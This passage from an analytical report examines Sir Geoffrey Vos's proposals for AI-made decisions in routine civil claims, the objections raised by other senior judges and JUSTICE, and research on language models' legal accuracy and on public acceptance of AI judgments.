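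Vos mentioned a service that the American Arbitration Association and its international division had announced in December 2025. It handles two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone. AI assesses the claims and drafts the award, then a human arbitrator tests its reasoning and reviews the result. Vos said in Sydney that the limit was either $25,000 or $50,000. Because a human has the final say, the decision is still machine-assisted, and Vos's worry about hurried checking applies to the service as much as to a court.

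Arbitration would be a sensible place to learn how well AI decides disputes, since the businesses involved have chosen it. But a small subcontractor who signs a developer's standard terms may have had little choice. A court could infer little from an agreement between two large companies about whether a driver or tenant had freely chosen to have a machine decide their case.

### Appeals to a human judge

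Vos became less definite about appeals. In 2023 he said that an appeal to a human judge must always be available. In 2024 he said that a right of appeal would "probably add" to people's confidence in machine decisions about matters such as injury damages. In June and August 2026 he asked whether a final appeal to a human judge should be "retained in every case", but did not answer the question.

Vos had not abandoned the idea of an appeal to a human judge. In Edinburgh he said that human judges would surely still be needed for final appeals about people's basic legal rights, and in June he said that depriving people of a final human decision raised fundamental questions about the rule of law. His later position seems to be that serious cases need a human appeal, while Parliament might decide that some minor ones do not. That would be a large concession, because a mistaken decision about £300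 could then be final without a judge having considered it. Vos never specified whether the judge hearing an appeal would consider the case afresh or only correct clear mistakes.

The speeches in which he named particular civil disputes compare as follows.

| Speech | Disputes named | Role of AI | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023, Law Society of Scotland | Very minor decisions; perhaps commercial and compensation disputes | Decide | Parties know who decides; appeal to a human always available |
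| November 2024, Oxford | Injury damages and lost earnings | Decide simple matters, advise on harder ones | Appeal would help; consent and notice inadequate |
| October 2025, Legal Geek | Injury damages | Decide | Public debate first |
| December 2025, housing lawyers | Many property disputes | Decide | Debate needed on loss of a home |
| February 2026, Old Bailey | Minor disputes | Decide or advise | Humans make final decisions unless people agree otherwise in advance |
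| April 2026, Exeter | Routine cases, injury damages | Inform or direct decisions | Parties' agreement at first |
| April 2026, Edinburgh | Routine cases, injury damages | Inform or make decisions | Informed consent and legislation |
| June 2026, arbitration | Commercial arbitrations, injury damages, small disputes | Decide some, assist with others | Agreement in arbitration; legislation for courts |
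| August 2026, Sydney | Injury and medical negligence damages, share valuations, small disputes | Decide | Informed consent and legislation |

### Predictions and recommendations

Much of what Vos said in these speeches was a forecast rather than an argument for AI judges. He predicted that AI would decide cases in some fields, that litigants would come to accept this, and that change would be slow at first and might then accelerate. His recommendations were more cautious. He wanted an urgent public debate about which decisions should stay with humans, clear limits before economic pressure determined them, and legislation before any court replaced a judge with AI. He did not propose a pilot, a draft bill or a starting date.

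Vos leaned towards allowing AI decisions. At Legal Geek he put the burden on opponents to explain why AI should not assess injury damages, and in Sydney he warned against "illogically holding AI to a different standard" from humans. The closest his speeches come to a proposal is that courts should be able to offer machine-made decisions in routine civil cases, if Parliament allows it and the parties give informed consent.

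The words "inevitable" and "dictate" also need care. Cheaper decisions will certainly tempt a government with overloaded courts, but that does not show that the decisions would be good enough. Vos acknowledged this in Edinburgh, where he said that pressure to adopt machine-made decisions would be greatest in systems with the most cases, and that those responding to it might not sufficiently consider whether such decisions suited the disputes. The employment tribunals, for example, have a growing backlog, but they would be a poor place to start because many of their claims depend on whether a manager or a worker is telling the truth.

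### Other judges and the position in late 2026

No other senior judge in England and Wales seems to have made the same proposal. Lord Sales, deputy president of the Supreme Court, came closest to sharing Vos's expectations about the technology. In November 2026 he predicted that, as people used AI more, the lawyers and judges overseeing it might become a smaller but better-trained "expert cadre", as Hilborne (2026) reported in *Sales*. He was describing judges who supervise AI, whereas Vos's proposal would let the parties agree to do without a judge.

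Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, opposed the idea. He accepted that AI could help manage and summarise large amounts of material, but wrote in the Daily Telegraph that it should never displace the human role of judging, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. Vos described Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, as taking a "relatively conservative" approach that stressed bias, hallucinations and the difficulty of knowing how a model reaches its answers.

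Birss, who succeeded Vos, is enthusiastic about AI as a tool. In October 2026, while Vos was still Master of the Rolls, Birss spoke of AI's "potentially transformative implications for justice" and promised a "cautious but positive" approach (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). The judiciary's position statement, which Birss issued that month, allows AI to support court work but not to replace judicial decision-making, as Scottish Legal News' *England* reported. Vos retired on 31 October, the date he had given in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Master of the Rolls announces forthcoming retirement from the judiciary* (2026). The courts still had neither the legislation nor the tested models that he had said they would need.

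## Objections to AI-made judgments and the replies

Much of the case against AI judges comes from Vos himself. In *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos (2025) told a human rights conference at Durham University on 15 May that courts differ from every other body that makes decisions about people, and that an AI could probably not count as a court. Other senior judges and the charity JUSTICE have raised similar objections, some more forcefully. Most of these objections have a reasonable answer when the parties dispute only an amount of money. They are harder to answer when somebody has to decide who is telling the truth, or when one side brings thousands of claims and the other defends one.

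### Courts as the last resort

Vos asked his Durham audience to assume that AI would become hugely capable and would stop hallucinating (inventing facts or cases). Many lawyers he spoke to rejected this. The assumption makes the speech more useful, because the objections that remain do not depend on AI being bad at law. He was also wary of predicting what the public would refuse. He remembered a school debate in which most people thought nobody would ever accept speed cameras.

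Vos's central argument was that people have recourse after a bad AI decision outside the courts, but a court's own decision is "the end of the road". He said AI already decides many pensions, benefits and prices, and people generally do not object. Someone who thinks their pension is wrong can go to court, and a client who distrusts an AI's legal advice can ask a human lawyer.

If the loser can appeal to a human judge, the AI's decision is not final. Vos accepted that many people would then ask why AI should not make the routine decisions first. But an appeal helps only people with the money and time to pursue it. The driver who wanted £1,073 for his knee and got £700 might have to pay a fee, ask for permission and wait months to argue about £373, so for him the AI's decision would probably be final in practice. How strong this objection is therefore depends less on the AI than on how cheap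 and easy it is to appeal.

### Reasons that nobody can trace

Vos said that courts could track the results of machine-made decisions but would find it increasingly difficult to check the method. Dame Victoria Sharp, President of the King's Bench Division of the High Court, explained why in *Artificial Reason and Algorithmic Process* (2025). She said that an AI model's answer comes from calculations spread across countless numerical settings, so even its engineers cannot follow a chain of legal steps from the evidence to the result. When asked for its reasons, the model runs a new calculation, which may be unrelated to the one that produced the answer. Many current models write out their working before they answer, which helps, but the working may leave out whatever determined the result.

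An AI might award £700 for a driver's knee injury and explain that people with similar injuries recovered in four months. If the AI did not reach the figure that way, an appeal judge who finds the explanation convincing has still not checked the decision. Vos said that in experiments in some countries AI had given equally compelling reasons for opposite results, so the persuasiveness of a judgment is weak evidence that it is correct.

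A human judge may also reach a decision by instinct and write reasons to justify it afterwards. Adams Bhatti (2025), in *AI in our Justice System*, a report for JUSTICE, answered that people can question human decision-makers, hold them accountable and rebuke them for discrimination. This is only partly convincing, because nobody cross-examines a district judge about her reasoning. The loser appeals against the reasons she gave, and could do the same with an AI's judgment, for example by showing that the AI misread a medical report. Researchers can also test an AI for discrimination more thoroughly than a judge would allow, by giving it the same case a thousand times and changing only the claimant's name.

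Sharp also asked who would be responsible for an AI's judgment: the judge who adopted it, the AI's developers, the government that supplied the AI, or nobody. Adams Bhatti gave an example of what can happen when people cannot challenge a computer. The Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters, who run its local branches, using computer-generated evidence that the courts presumed to be reliable. Defence lawyers could not effectively contest this evidence, and the courts wrongly convicted many of their clients.

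Parliament could solve the legal part of this problem by making a named public body responsible for the AI's mistakes. The practical part is harder, because the builder's customer will not hire a software expert for a £2,000 dispute. Somebody would have to test the model publicly before she encountered it.

### Training, bias and ownership

Vos also worried that litigants might not know how developers had trained the AI or what they had done to reduce bias. According to Adams Bhatti, the justice system has more gaps in its data than any other public service. Past judgments are also an imperfect guide, because judges saw only the evidence the parties gave them and higher courts later overturned some decisions. For example, if judges had tended to award less to people without lawyers, a model trained on those awards might do the same. Its decisions would then enter the record, and the next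 model would learn the same bias from them.

Human judges have biases too, and AI can help to find them. Adams Bhatti described American research that measured judges' attitudes to gender by counting how often their opinions linked men with careers and women with families. A biased model may be easier to correct than a biased judiciary, because one correction would apply in every court that used it. Until then, the bias would affect decisions in all those courts. Finding it would require good data on who wins and loses, and public bodies have a poor record of disclosure. By January 2025 they had published only 23 records under a transparency standard for algorithms that was supposed to be compulsory for central government.

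Several judges worry about who owns the models. In *Supreme Court president raises alarm over AI deciding legal cases*, Botsford (2026) reported that Lord Reed, the Supreme Court's president, complained that AI is difficult to regulate because a few companies in a single country own it. Lord Briggs, who designed the 2016 online court plan and now sits in the Supreme Court, agrees. In *AI and Civil Justice* (Briggs, 2026), he contrasted judges, who swear an oath and perform a public service, with mainly American corporations that owe the UK no loyalty and "are just there to make money".

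Sharp (2026), in *Without Fear or Favour*, described a slower danger, "system capture", in which courts could come to depend on a few commercial systems whose owners update them invisibly. A model that ministers buy might also reflect their priorities, such as speed, without anyone acting improperly. This would matter most in disputes with the state, such as benefits appeals, where the tribunal would be relying on software that the government, one of the parties, had chosen.

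The courts could avoid updates they cannot see by running a fixed version of a model on their own computers. They still would not know everything about its training, but litigants would face the same model that independent testers had examined.

### Discretion and disputed facts

Many questions judges decide have no single right answer. Vos gave the example of whether to excuse a party who has broken a procedural rule. Two sensible judges might differ over the customer who waited six months before challenging her default judgment, and an appeal court would not overturn either decision merely because it disagreed.

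Other judges chose weightier examples. Reed mentioned the Supreme Court's 87-page decision on the meaning of the word "woman", which he said had "no mathematical solution". Sharp mentioned a child's best interests and the balance between free speech and reputation. According to Irish Legal News, Lord Sumption, the retired Supreme Court justice, wrote that a judge's impressions and moral and emotional responses matter as well as logic.

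Few small claims raise questions like these. In an ordinary claim, the range of acceptable answers supports the case for AI. If a judge could properly award anything from £700 to £1,000 for the driver's knee injury, an AI award of £850 is also proper. The AI would probably award about the same to the next driver with the same injury, while two district judges might award different amounts. Vos worried about two machines reaching opposite answers, but litigants already run that risk with human judges.

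The question of authority remains. When either outcome is lawful, the losing party has to accept the decision because of who made it, and the law currently gives that decision to judges.

Disputed facts, such as whether a customer agreed to pay for extra work, raise a different difficulty because there is a right answer but nobody can look it up. Adams Bhatti's warning against treating judgments as "absolute truth" is particularly important here, because old judgments record which witness a judge believed, and that witness may not have been telling the truth. A model trained on them could become very good at predicting judges' decisions and still be no better than judges at spotting a liar. Testers would struggle to measure how well it spotted liars, because they would not know who had lied either.

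### Whether the law would stop developing

Other critics share Vos's worry that AI could stop the law from developing. Sharp described a "closed loop" in which AI judgments become case law, later models learn from those judgments, and the law gradually loses touch with society. Adams Bhatti added that AI might entrench an interpretation that lawyers would otherwise have tested and changed.

County Court decisions do not bind other courts, so an AI could value thousands of knee injuries without stopping the law from developing, provided that human judges still decided the cases that set precedents. But those cases can start in the County Court. The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on whiplash combined with other injuries began with ordinary claims there. If both sides had agreed to accept an AI's figure, the higher courts might not have considered the question. A court that used AI would need a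 way to send new legal points to a judge, and the AI would have to be able to recognise them.

### Empathy and the losing side

At Durham, Vos said machines cannot feel empathy or show mercy, and cannot "laugh or cry". Sumption thought one of a judge's most important qualities was the ability to empathise with people's "aspirations, their failings and their follies".

Empathy may help a judge reach a better decision. A judge who understands how a tenant fell behind on her rent after losing her job may see that she can realistically catch up. The objection that AI lacks empathy is therefore partly about accuracy, and a capable AI might reach the same conclusion from the same facts without feeling anything. But the tenant may also want a person to hear her, whatever the result. Sharp argued that even if AI could perfectly predict what judges would decide, people might still object that "no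 one is actually judging".

Sumption predicted that people would accept a decision against them less readily from a machine than from a human. Reed asked an audience of students whether they would trust the legal process if AI ruled against them in a dispute over a child, and suspected that they would not. Both are experienced judges, but they were guessing about other people, and Vos had already met academics who guessed the opposite. Vos also pointed out that trust in a court is hard to assess because about half of the people who use it lose.

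The objection is weaker for a simple money claim, because an insurer has no feelings to consider and the driver may care more about getting paid soon than about meeting a district judge. Neilson (2026), in *‘Work with the grain’*, reported that Vos urged Australian lawyers and judges to embrace AI for the sake of public confidence and access to justice.

### Whether an AI can be an "independent and impartial tribunal"

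By the time of the Durham speech, Vos had come to think that an AI probably could not satisfy Article 6, though he could "see both sides of that argument". He reasoned that training determines a machine's response, so it can only mimic independence. He admitted that upbringing and education shape humans too, but said people already understand "independent" to allow for this. He thought the crucial difference was that machines have no human emotions.

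Control by the government seems a better reason to doubt an AI judge's independence than its lack of warmth. Independence ordinarily means freedom from pressure by the government or the parties, and a judge can have that without being warm. Sharp pointed out that since 1701 the law has let senior judges hold office during good behaviour, and that only a vote of both Houses of Parliament can remove them. Unless Parliament created a similar protection for AI judges, a minister could replace a model that kept ruling against the government.

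Vos noticed that his own view, that an AI cannot be a proper tribunal, might mean a court breaches Article 6 every time machine learning informs a judge's decision. The article might then need softening. This is probably too pessimistic, because a judge who takes advice and then makes up her own mind is still the tribunal. Sharp cited a 2025 book chapter on whether Article 6 contains a right to a human judge, by Mimi Zou and Ellen Lefley, who also led the work on JUSTICE's report.

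Lord Sales, deputy president of the Supreme Court, suggested two ways round the problem in the November 2026 speech that Hilborne reported. The first was consent, since the case law on Article 6 already lets people give up rights if they do so voluntarily and with proper information. The second was for AI to make the initial decision as a specialist and for a human court to review it. If he is right, the AI would not itself have to be an independent tribunal, as long as the losing party could take the case to one. The European Court of Human Rights accepts a similar arrangement for some administrative decisions. Sales thought this might suit regulatory, planning or welfare cases, and he called low-value civil disputes an "obvious possible field of experimentation". He did not recommend a particular scheme.

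### Cost pressure and judges who only approve

Even if Article 6 may prevent a government from replacing its judges with AI, it does not prevent pressure on them to work faster. At Durham, Vos repeated his concern that cost would reduce judges to endorsing an AI's advice. This objection applies to machine-assisted decisions, which the judiciary's official position allows.

Briggs expected a "tsunami" of small and medium claims because an AI can draft a claim in seconds, while judges and court staff need far longer just to read it. The civil courts used to make a surplus of about £100 million a year, which might have paid for more judges, but the pandemic wiped it out. He doubted that taxpayers would make up the difference and thought it wrong to hold back claims by raising court fees. Help with summaries, research and spelling would not save nearly enough time, which leaves using AI for the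 decisions themselves. Briggs imagined an AI that worked through a whole case and drafted the judgment for a judge to approve, but he doubted that this would still give litigants the human judge they expected.

People tend to trust automated output too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. Adams Bhatti thought that high caseloads in the lower courts would encourage this even among skilled users. Sharp feared a subtler effect, in which attractive wording narrows the judge's own analysis.

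Sales was more concerned about the next generation. He said that judges who stop researching, analysing and writing will lose those skills. Courts would then insist that humans check AI judgments while "progressively eliminating the training" that enables people to check them. He proposed that some lawyers, and perhaps judges, do part of their training without AI.

The Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, thinks that judges can keep routine work, which AI could do, separate from judging. In the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Annual evidence session with the Lady Chief Justice* (2026) on 10 June, she said that nobody was talking about "AIs doing the judging". Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026) reported that she wanted AI to do "the laundry so that judges can do the art". Transcribing a hearing is clearly routine work, but summarising a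 file is harder to classify. If a district judge has ten minutes for a possession hearing and reads only the AI's summary, the tenant may lose her home because of something the AI left out.

Briggs looked to Brazil, where the courts have a backlog of about 80 million cases and judges make an average of nine decisions per working day. Brazilian rules make judges personally responsible for decisions they reach with commercial AI models, and the courts' internal system must record any use of AI. Personal responsibility will not do much to ensure that judges check the AI's work carefully when they have less than an hour for each case. The records could help more if they also showed how often each judge changed the AI's draft, because they would then identify judges who never made changes.

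This objection also partly supports Vos's proposal. If hurried judges would just sign what the AI wrote, litigants might be better off with an openly AI-made decision and a proper appeal than with a decision that a judge had signed but barely read.

### Unequal parties in small claims

A parking company may bring thousands of claims, while the motorist defends one. The company could learn which wording and evidence succeed with an AI judge, then use them in every later claim. It can do this with human judges too, but they differ from one another, so what it learns from one is less useful with the others. If a single model decided every case, a successful trick would work everywhere until somebody noticed.

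Adams Bhatti feared that the parties' own use of AI would widen the gap, because ordinary people may be unable to afford the best tools. The evidence so far is mixed. Briggs noted that free or cheap chatbots can already draft a passable claim and give basic legal advice. Carr told peers that AI could improve access to justice by helping people without lawyers to draft their submissions. In many defended claims only the claimant has a lawyer, so a free chatbot may help the defendant most. An AI judge is a separate matter, and a court that used one would need to publish how often companies and individuals won.

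Digital exclusion would also take a new form. The online rules let people without lawyers use paper, but that does little for someone who cannot explain herself in writing. In a dispute over a kitchen, for example, a district judge can ask the customer at a hearing what she meant. If an AI decided on the documents alone, she might lose because she had described the kitchen badly. An AI that interviewed her by telephone, in her own language if necessary, would be fairer. People who turned the AI down would have to wait for a judge, so those least comfortable with technology would tend to wait longest.

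Open justice is the principle that the public can see what courts do. Sharp quoted Jeremy Bentham's line that "publicity is the very soul of justice". No reporter can attend an AI's two-minute assessment of uploaded papers. However, few people watch small claims hearings now, and judges often give their reasons aloud without anyone publishing them. An AI could write reasons for every case at almost no cost, and Adams Bhatti suggested using AI to help anonymise judgments for publication. If the courts published AI-made decisions, they could be easier to scrutinise than a district judge's.

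The last objection is that poor people would have their cases decided by machines while rich people still got human judges. Briggs guessed that the average taxpayer might let a robot decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle, but would want a human if the case threatened their liberty, home, access to their children or financial survival. Allocating cases by what a person stands to lose is better than setting a fixed limit in pounds, since £2,000 is trivial to an insurer but could ruin a low-income family. However, a court would need to ask about the defendant's circumstances before sending a case to the AI, which would reduce the saving.

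### Delay as a denial of justice

Supporters of AI can answer nearly all of these objections by arguing that slow justice is also unfair. Article 6 itself guarantees a hearing "within a reasonable time". The builder who waits 41 weeks for a small claims trial may have to borrow money in the meantime, and both sides' memories will fade. Vos told his Old Bailey audience that AI would be able to provide or assist with outcomes in "a tiny fraction of the time" that humans need.

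Sharp opposes AI judges but accepts that delay "undermines justice". She was speaking about the criminal courts. The Crown Court had 80,203 open cases at the end of 2025, of which 21,002 had been open for a year or more. She thought it would be irresponsible not to use AI for work such as listing and transcription. But she blamed much of the problem on underfunding, and she did not want AI to replace the investment that ministers had promised. The Ministry of Justice's funding for HMCTS was 21% lower in real terms in 2019–20 than in 2010–11.

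She is right about the cause, but the builder cannot benefit from money that ministers have not provided. For him, the fair comparison is between an AI's decision now and a district judge's in nine months, because the well-funded court does not exist. JUSTICE's framework usefully includes checking whether another solution would work better. In London and the south-east, where a shortage of salaried district judges causes some of the worst delays, hiring more of them would shorten the queue without raising any of these objections.

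AI decisions could also fail to reduce delays. If quick and cheap decisions attracted many more claims and a fair share of the losers appealed, a new backlog would form among the appeals waiting for human judges.

### Who should make the choice

Briggs called the use of AI instead of judges a "democratic question", which the public should answer because it pays for the courts and has to live with their decisions. He also wanted complete openness about how far AI was already helping judges or replacing them. His position is consistent with Vos's view that Parliament would have to legislate. Briggs hoped judges would contribute to the debate by explaining to the public what human judges do that AI cannot.

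JUSTICE does not reject AI outright. Adams Bhatti proposed that any AI tool should improve access to justice, the fairness of decisions or public scrutiny. She also wanted "a red line" where serious risks could not be controlled, with everyone involved having a duty to stop until the problem was resolved. The report covers everything from policing to legal research, so it gives no specific verdict on an AI deciding a £2,000 claim. Its tests would probably allow a careful pilot on injury damages sooner than one on claims that depend on disputed conversations.

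Professional bodies have said less about AI judges. Family Law's *Law Society warns agentic AI is outpacing justice system safeguards* reports the Law Society's warning that safeguards in the justice system are falling behind agentic AI, which can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, and the Public Law Project, a legal charity, do not appear to have published a position on whether AI should decide civil claims.

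### Which objections depend on the dispute

The strength of each objection depends on what the AI has to decide. The table compares three decisions from the earlier examples, on the assumption that both sides accept the medical evidence about the driver's knee.

| Objection | Valuing the knee injury | Excusing the customer's six-month delay | Deciding whether she agreed to extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
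| Nobody can trace the reasons | Applies, but past awards offer a check | Applies | Applies, with little to check against |
| Hidden bias and commercial control | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| No single right answer | Weak, because a range is acceptable | Strong | Does not apply |
| The law stops developing | Weak if judges take new points | Moderate | Weak, because findings of fact set no precedent |
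| Lack of empathy | Weak | Strong | Strong, because the loser may feel branded a liar |
| Judges merely approve drafts | Weak, because checking is quick | Moderate | Strong, because checking may mean hearing the witnesses again |

Untraceable reasons, hidden bias and commercial control are problems with every AI decision, because they come from the model and its owner. Fixed-rule software largely avoids them. Independent testing, published results and clear legal responsibility would do much to address them in AI. Testing is less helpful in answering objections about empathy and discretion, which are partly about who ought to decide, and in cases with disputed facts, where testers lack reliable answers to compare with the AI's.

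The value of a claim is a poor guide to which of these problems it will raise. Janes (2026), in *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases*, reported that Joanna Smith, a High Court judge, said there was "definitely scope" for AI in decision-making and gave traffic and parking disputes as examples. Many of these disputes must be simple, involving only a photograph, a time and a fixed charge. But if the motorist says a van hid the warning sign, the outcome of a £100 claim depends on whether she is telling the truth, and her opponent may be a company that has argued the same point hundreds of times.

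## Evidence on AI accuracy in legal decisions and on public acceptance

Vos's proposal depends on the predictions that AI will decide many routine cases as reliably as judges and that people will accept its decisions. Recent experiments give the first prediction some support, because the best AI models applied the law to settled facts more consistently than human judges did. Researchers have tested AI much less on claims where two people contradict each other and neither has good evidence. British surveys mostly count against the second prediction, though respondents answered questions about imaginary cases rather than their own.

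### An American car accident and a war crimes appeal

The most impressive result for AI comes from *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), which gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a test that 61 US federal judges had already taken. In the test, a woman is seriously injured in a car that her friend is driving. Another judge has already found the facts and valued her pain and similar losses at $750,000. The remaining question is which state's law applies. Kansas law, as the test presents it, limits this compensation to $250,000, while Nebraska law has no limit.

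In half of the versions the court sits in Wyoming, which has a fixed rule that applies the law of the state where the accident happened. In the others it sits in South Dakota, which has a looser standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The test's designers took this to be the state where both people lived. They also swapped the two states and made either the injured woman or the driver more likeable, which produced eight versions. GPT-5 decided each version 25 times and gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs. The judges, who had 50 minutes, gave the correct answer 52% of the time.

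The judges seemed reluctant to limit the woman's compensation. The law required the limit in 46% of their cases, but only 31% of the judges applied it. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 measurably favoured the more likeable person.

The real gap is probably smaller than 100% against 52%. Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard has a single right answer, so some of the "wrong" judges may have been using discretion that the law gave them. The judges also had no clerks or colleagues to consult. And running one model 200 times is more like asking one person 200 times than asking 200 judges. But the Wyoming rule left little room for discretion, and in one of its four versions only a third of the judges followed it. (Each version had only about eight judges.)

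Results varied between models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but OpenAI's o4-mini scored 79% and its GPT-4.1 only 50%. GPT-4.1 always followed the South Dakota standard and never followed the Wyoming rule. The newest models did best, which fits Vos's forecast, but a court would still need to test the exact model it planned to use.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes an earlier test in which the same researchers gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal. The 31 US federal judges who took this test tended to favour a remorseful defendant over one who had ridiculed the tribunal, although the difference was legally irrelevant. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of the defendant's character, much as law students had done. The researchers could not prompt it to decide like the judges.

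*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025) says AI should support human judgment rather than replicate it, and does not conclude that AI is the better judge. Experienced judges may sometimes depart from the strict law to avoid an injustice, and few people would prefer a panel of law students. The law is meant to be applied strictly to a driver's £495 whiplash payment, but strictness is less obviously a virtue when a customer asks a court to excuse her six-month delay.

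### English appeals and persuasive advocates

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed: five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, five from Ireland and five from the United States. Four AI models wrote arguments for both sides. Another 20 models, or versions of models with different settings, then decided each case from a short summary and one argument from each side.

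The researchers assigned the advocates to the two sides at random, so each would have won about half the time if the quality of the advocacy had made no difference. The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on which model was deciding. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

Some of this effect is healthy, because a judge ought to respond to good arguments. No human judges took the test, and they might have shown a similar effect. The models' sensitivity to order is harder to excuse. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, between 11% and 58% of the results changed, with a range of 11% to 18% for the large commercial models. Part of this was ordinary inconsistency, since the same models gave their usual answer only 89% to 97% of the time when asked repeatedly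 without any arguments.

The order would probably matter much less in a simple parking claim than in these deliberately hard cases, but a small claim can be finely balanced too. A court could guard against this cheaply by running the model twice, the second time with the order reversed, and sending the case to a judge if the answers differed.

Tests of legal knowledge and writing have produced weaker results, mostly with older models. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes models taking the exam for members of a Polish appeal body. With access to legal materials, GPT-4.1 answered up to 88% of the test questions correctly. But across all the models, legal reasoning in the written judgments was less than 40% accurate, and the examiners worried that "deceptive fluency" would mislead inexperienced lawyers. The best evidence on a narrow field of English law is similar. Sargeant's review for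 the Nuffield Foundation, *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026), reports that GPT-4 scored 21% on insolvency questions, while the best version of a tool that looked up relevant law scored 55%.

These low scores are poor evidence about the models of late 2026. They do suggest that a court should test a model on the judgments it writes, because one that does well in a multiple-choice exam may still reason badly when it has to explain a decision.

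### Why matching past judgments proves little

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested AI models on past American appeals that had split the judges, and counted how often each model agreed with the court. GPT-4o agreed 54% of the time, Claude 3.5 53% and Gemini 1.5 46%, which looks no better than chance. However, in every case at least one experienced judge had disagreed with the court, so a model that sided with that judge was not necessarily wrong. The court's decision also helped to make the law, so the right answer may have been less clear beforehand.

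Human experts also struggle with this kind of test. In *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), Xie and colleagues asked two doctoral researchers in UK employment law to predict the outcomes of 1,371 employment tribunal cases from the facts and claims. They scored about 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match. A model that scored 0.8 would predict outcomes better than either researcher, but would not necessarily decide cases more fairly.

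Posner and Saran give further reasons for using invented cases. Most disputes end without a published judgment, so those with one are an unusual sample. Published judgments normally leave out much of the evidence the judge saw. A judgment may also have been in a model's training data, in which case the model could simply reproduce the outcome. County Court small claims would avoid this last problem, because their judgments are rarely published.

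### A disputed small claim with poor evidence

When an AI model is given a summary of a decided case, much of a judge's work has already been done, because the summary's writer knew which facts mattered, put them in order and stated the legal question. Suttle and Lillis used an AI model to write their English summaries from the judges' own opinions. In the car accident test, GPT-5 worked from fuller papers, but these included another judge's findings of fact. It never had to decide whether a witness was lying or how much the woman's injuries were worth.

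Suppose the builder says his customer agreed to pay £600 for extra cupboards, and she says she only asked for a price. The evidence is an undated photograph and half of a text message exchange. Neither has mentioned that her sister heard the conversation, because neither realises that this matters. A district judge might find this out by asking one question at the hearing.

People often leave out facts that a decision-maker needs. Jones (2026) reports in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* that Sargeant looked at more than 3,800 queries sent by over 1,000 people to a legal tool using GPT-4. Of these queries, 70% contained no facts about the person's situation. The guided questions in an online claim would draw out more, but a model deciding on the documents alone would still depend on what each side thought to include.

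Even an AI that interviewed both sides would have to apply the burden of proof. In a civil case, the builder must show that his account is more likely than not to be true. If the evidence is evenly balanced, he loses, however plausible a story a model could construct for him. The experiments on settled facts and split appeals did not test whether an AI would rule against him in that situation.

### Hallucination

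In Edinburgh in April 2026, Vos said events had "already largely" falsified sceptics' claims that AI would never stop hallucinating case names or facts. Research partly supports him. Sargeant describes tests by Dahl and colleagues (2024) in which older models answered direct questions about randomly chosen US federal cases. GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. Posner and Saran found no sign of hallucination in GPT-5's decisions on the car accident, but GPT-5 was given every cited case and statute, while the older models had to answer from memory.

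A model deciding a small claim would have the case file, so it could take facts such as the date of an invoice directly from the documents. This should prevent many invented facts, but it does not guarantee an accurate account of the file. Sargeant describes a Home Office pilot in which AI summarised transcripts of asylum interviews. Specialists checked every summary and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or incomplete. In tests that Magesh and colleagues published in 2025, older commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, even though they looked up the law. The maker of the tool with the highest rate disputed the finding.

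False citations still reach the courts. By early 2026 a barrister writing for Doughty Street Chambers had identified 38 UK cases involving hallucinated material, not all of it necessarily from AI. This count cannot show whether models are improving, because it also rises when more people use them and when judges check more carefully.

### British experiments on acceptance

The strongest British evidence on acceptance comes from two experiments by Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), which Sargeant describes in detail. They asked 1,186 people in the first and 1,242 in the second about a tribunal that handles benefits appeals. Some read about the existing process and others about the same process with help from AI, but a human judge made the decision in both.

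| What people thought | Existing process | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI summarises the case papers** | | |
| Strongly agreed that the judge could make an informed decision | 33.3% | 7.5% |
| Agreed that the process ensured fairness | 57.9% | 21.7% |
| **AI records and summarises the hearing** | | |
| Agreed that the process allowed an informed decision | 30.4% | 19.0% |
| Agreed that the process ensured fairness | 23.3% | 14.5% |

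The drop was large given that the AI only provided a summary, and many people saw the AI as a shortcut that judges should not take. It seems unlikely that they would have preferred the AI to make the decision as well. But approval of the existing process differed so much between the two experiments that the levels are hard to interpret, and the comparison within each experiment is more reliable. None of the participants had waited a year for their own appeal, and a faster result might have changed some minds.

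People are more accepting of advice from AI. Seabrooke and colleagues (2024) found that 45% of 105 UK participants were likely to use a language model for legal advice in future. Willingness ranged from 58% for tenancy problems to 25% for civil disputes, which is where the proposal would start. In experiments by Schneiders and colleagues (2025) with 288 people, participants who did not know the source were more willing to act on an AI's advice than on a lawyer's. The difference disappeared when they knew the source. People can ignore advice, so these studies do not show how they would react if an AI ordered them to pay £2,000.

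The Law Gazette reported that judges in focus groups doubted AI's ability to make judicial decisions, except in small money claims. One judge said that people "take comfort from having a human face".

### Evidence from other countries

Sargeant also collected foreign experiments, whose results are more varied. Fine and colleagues (2025) asked 1,800 people in the United States about judges who used no AI, used it as a supplement or relied on it entirely. People preferred judges who used no AI, and ratings fell most when the judge relied on AI alone. In Kenya, by contrast, Flanagan and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference in how 2,246 people responded to decisions informed by a human law clerk's analysis and those informed by an AI's. A judge still made the decision in both cases, so the Kenyan result supports using AI to assist judges more than using it to replace them.

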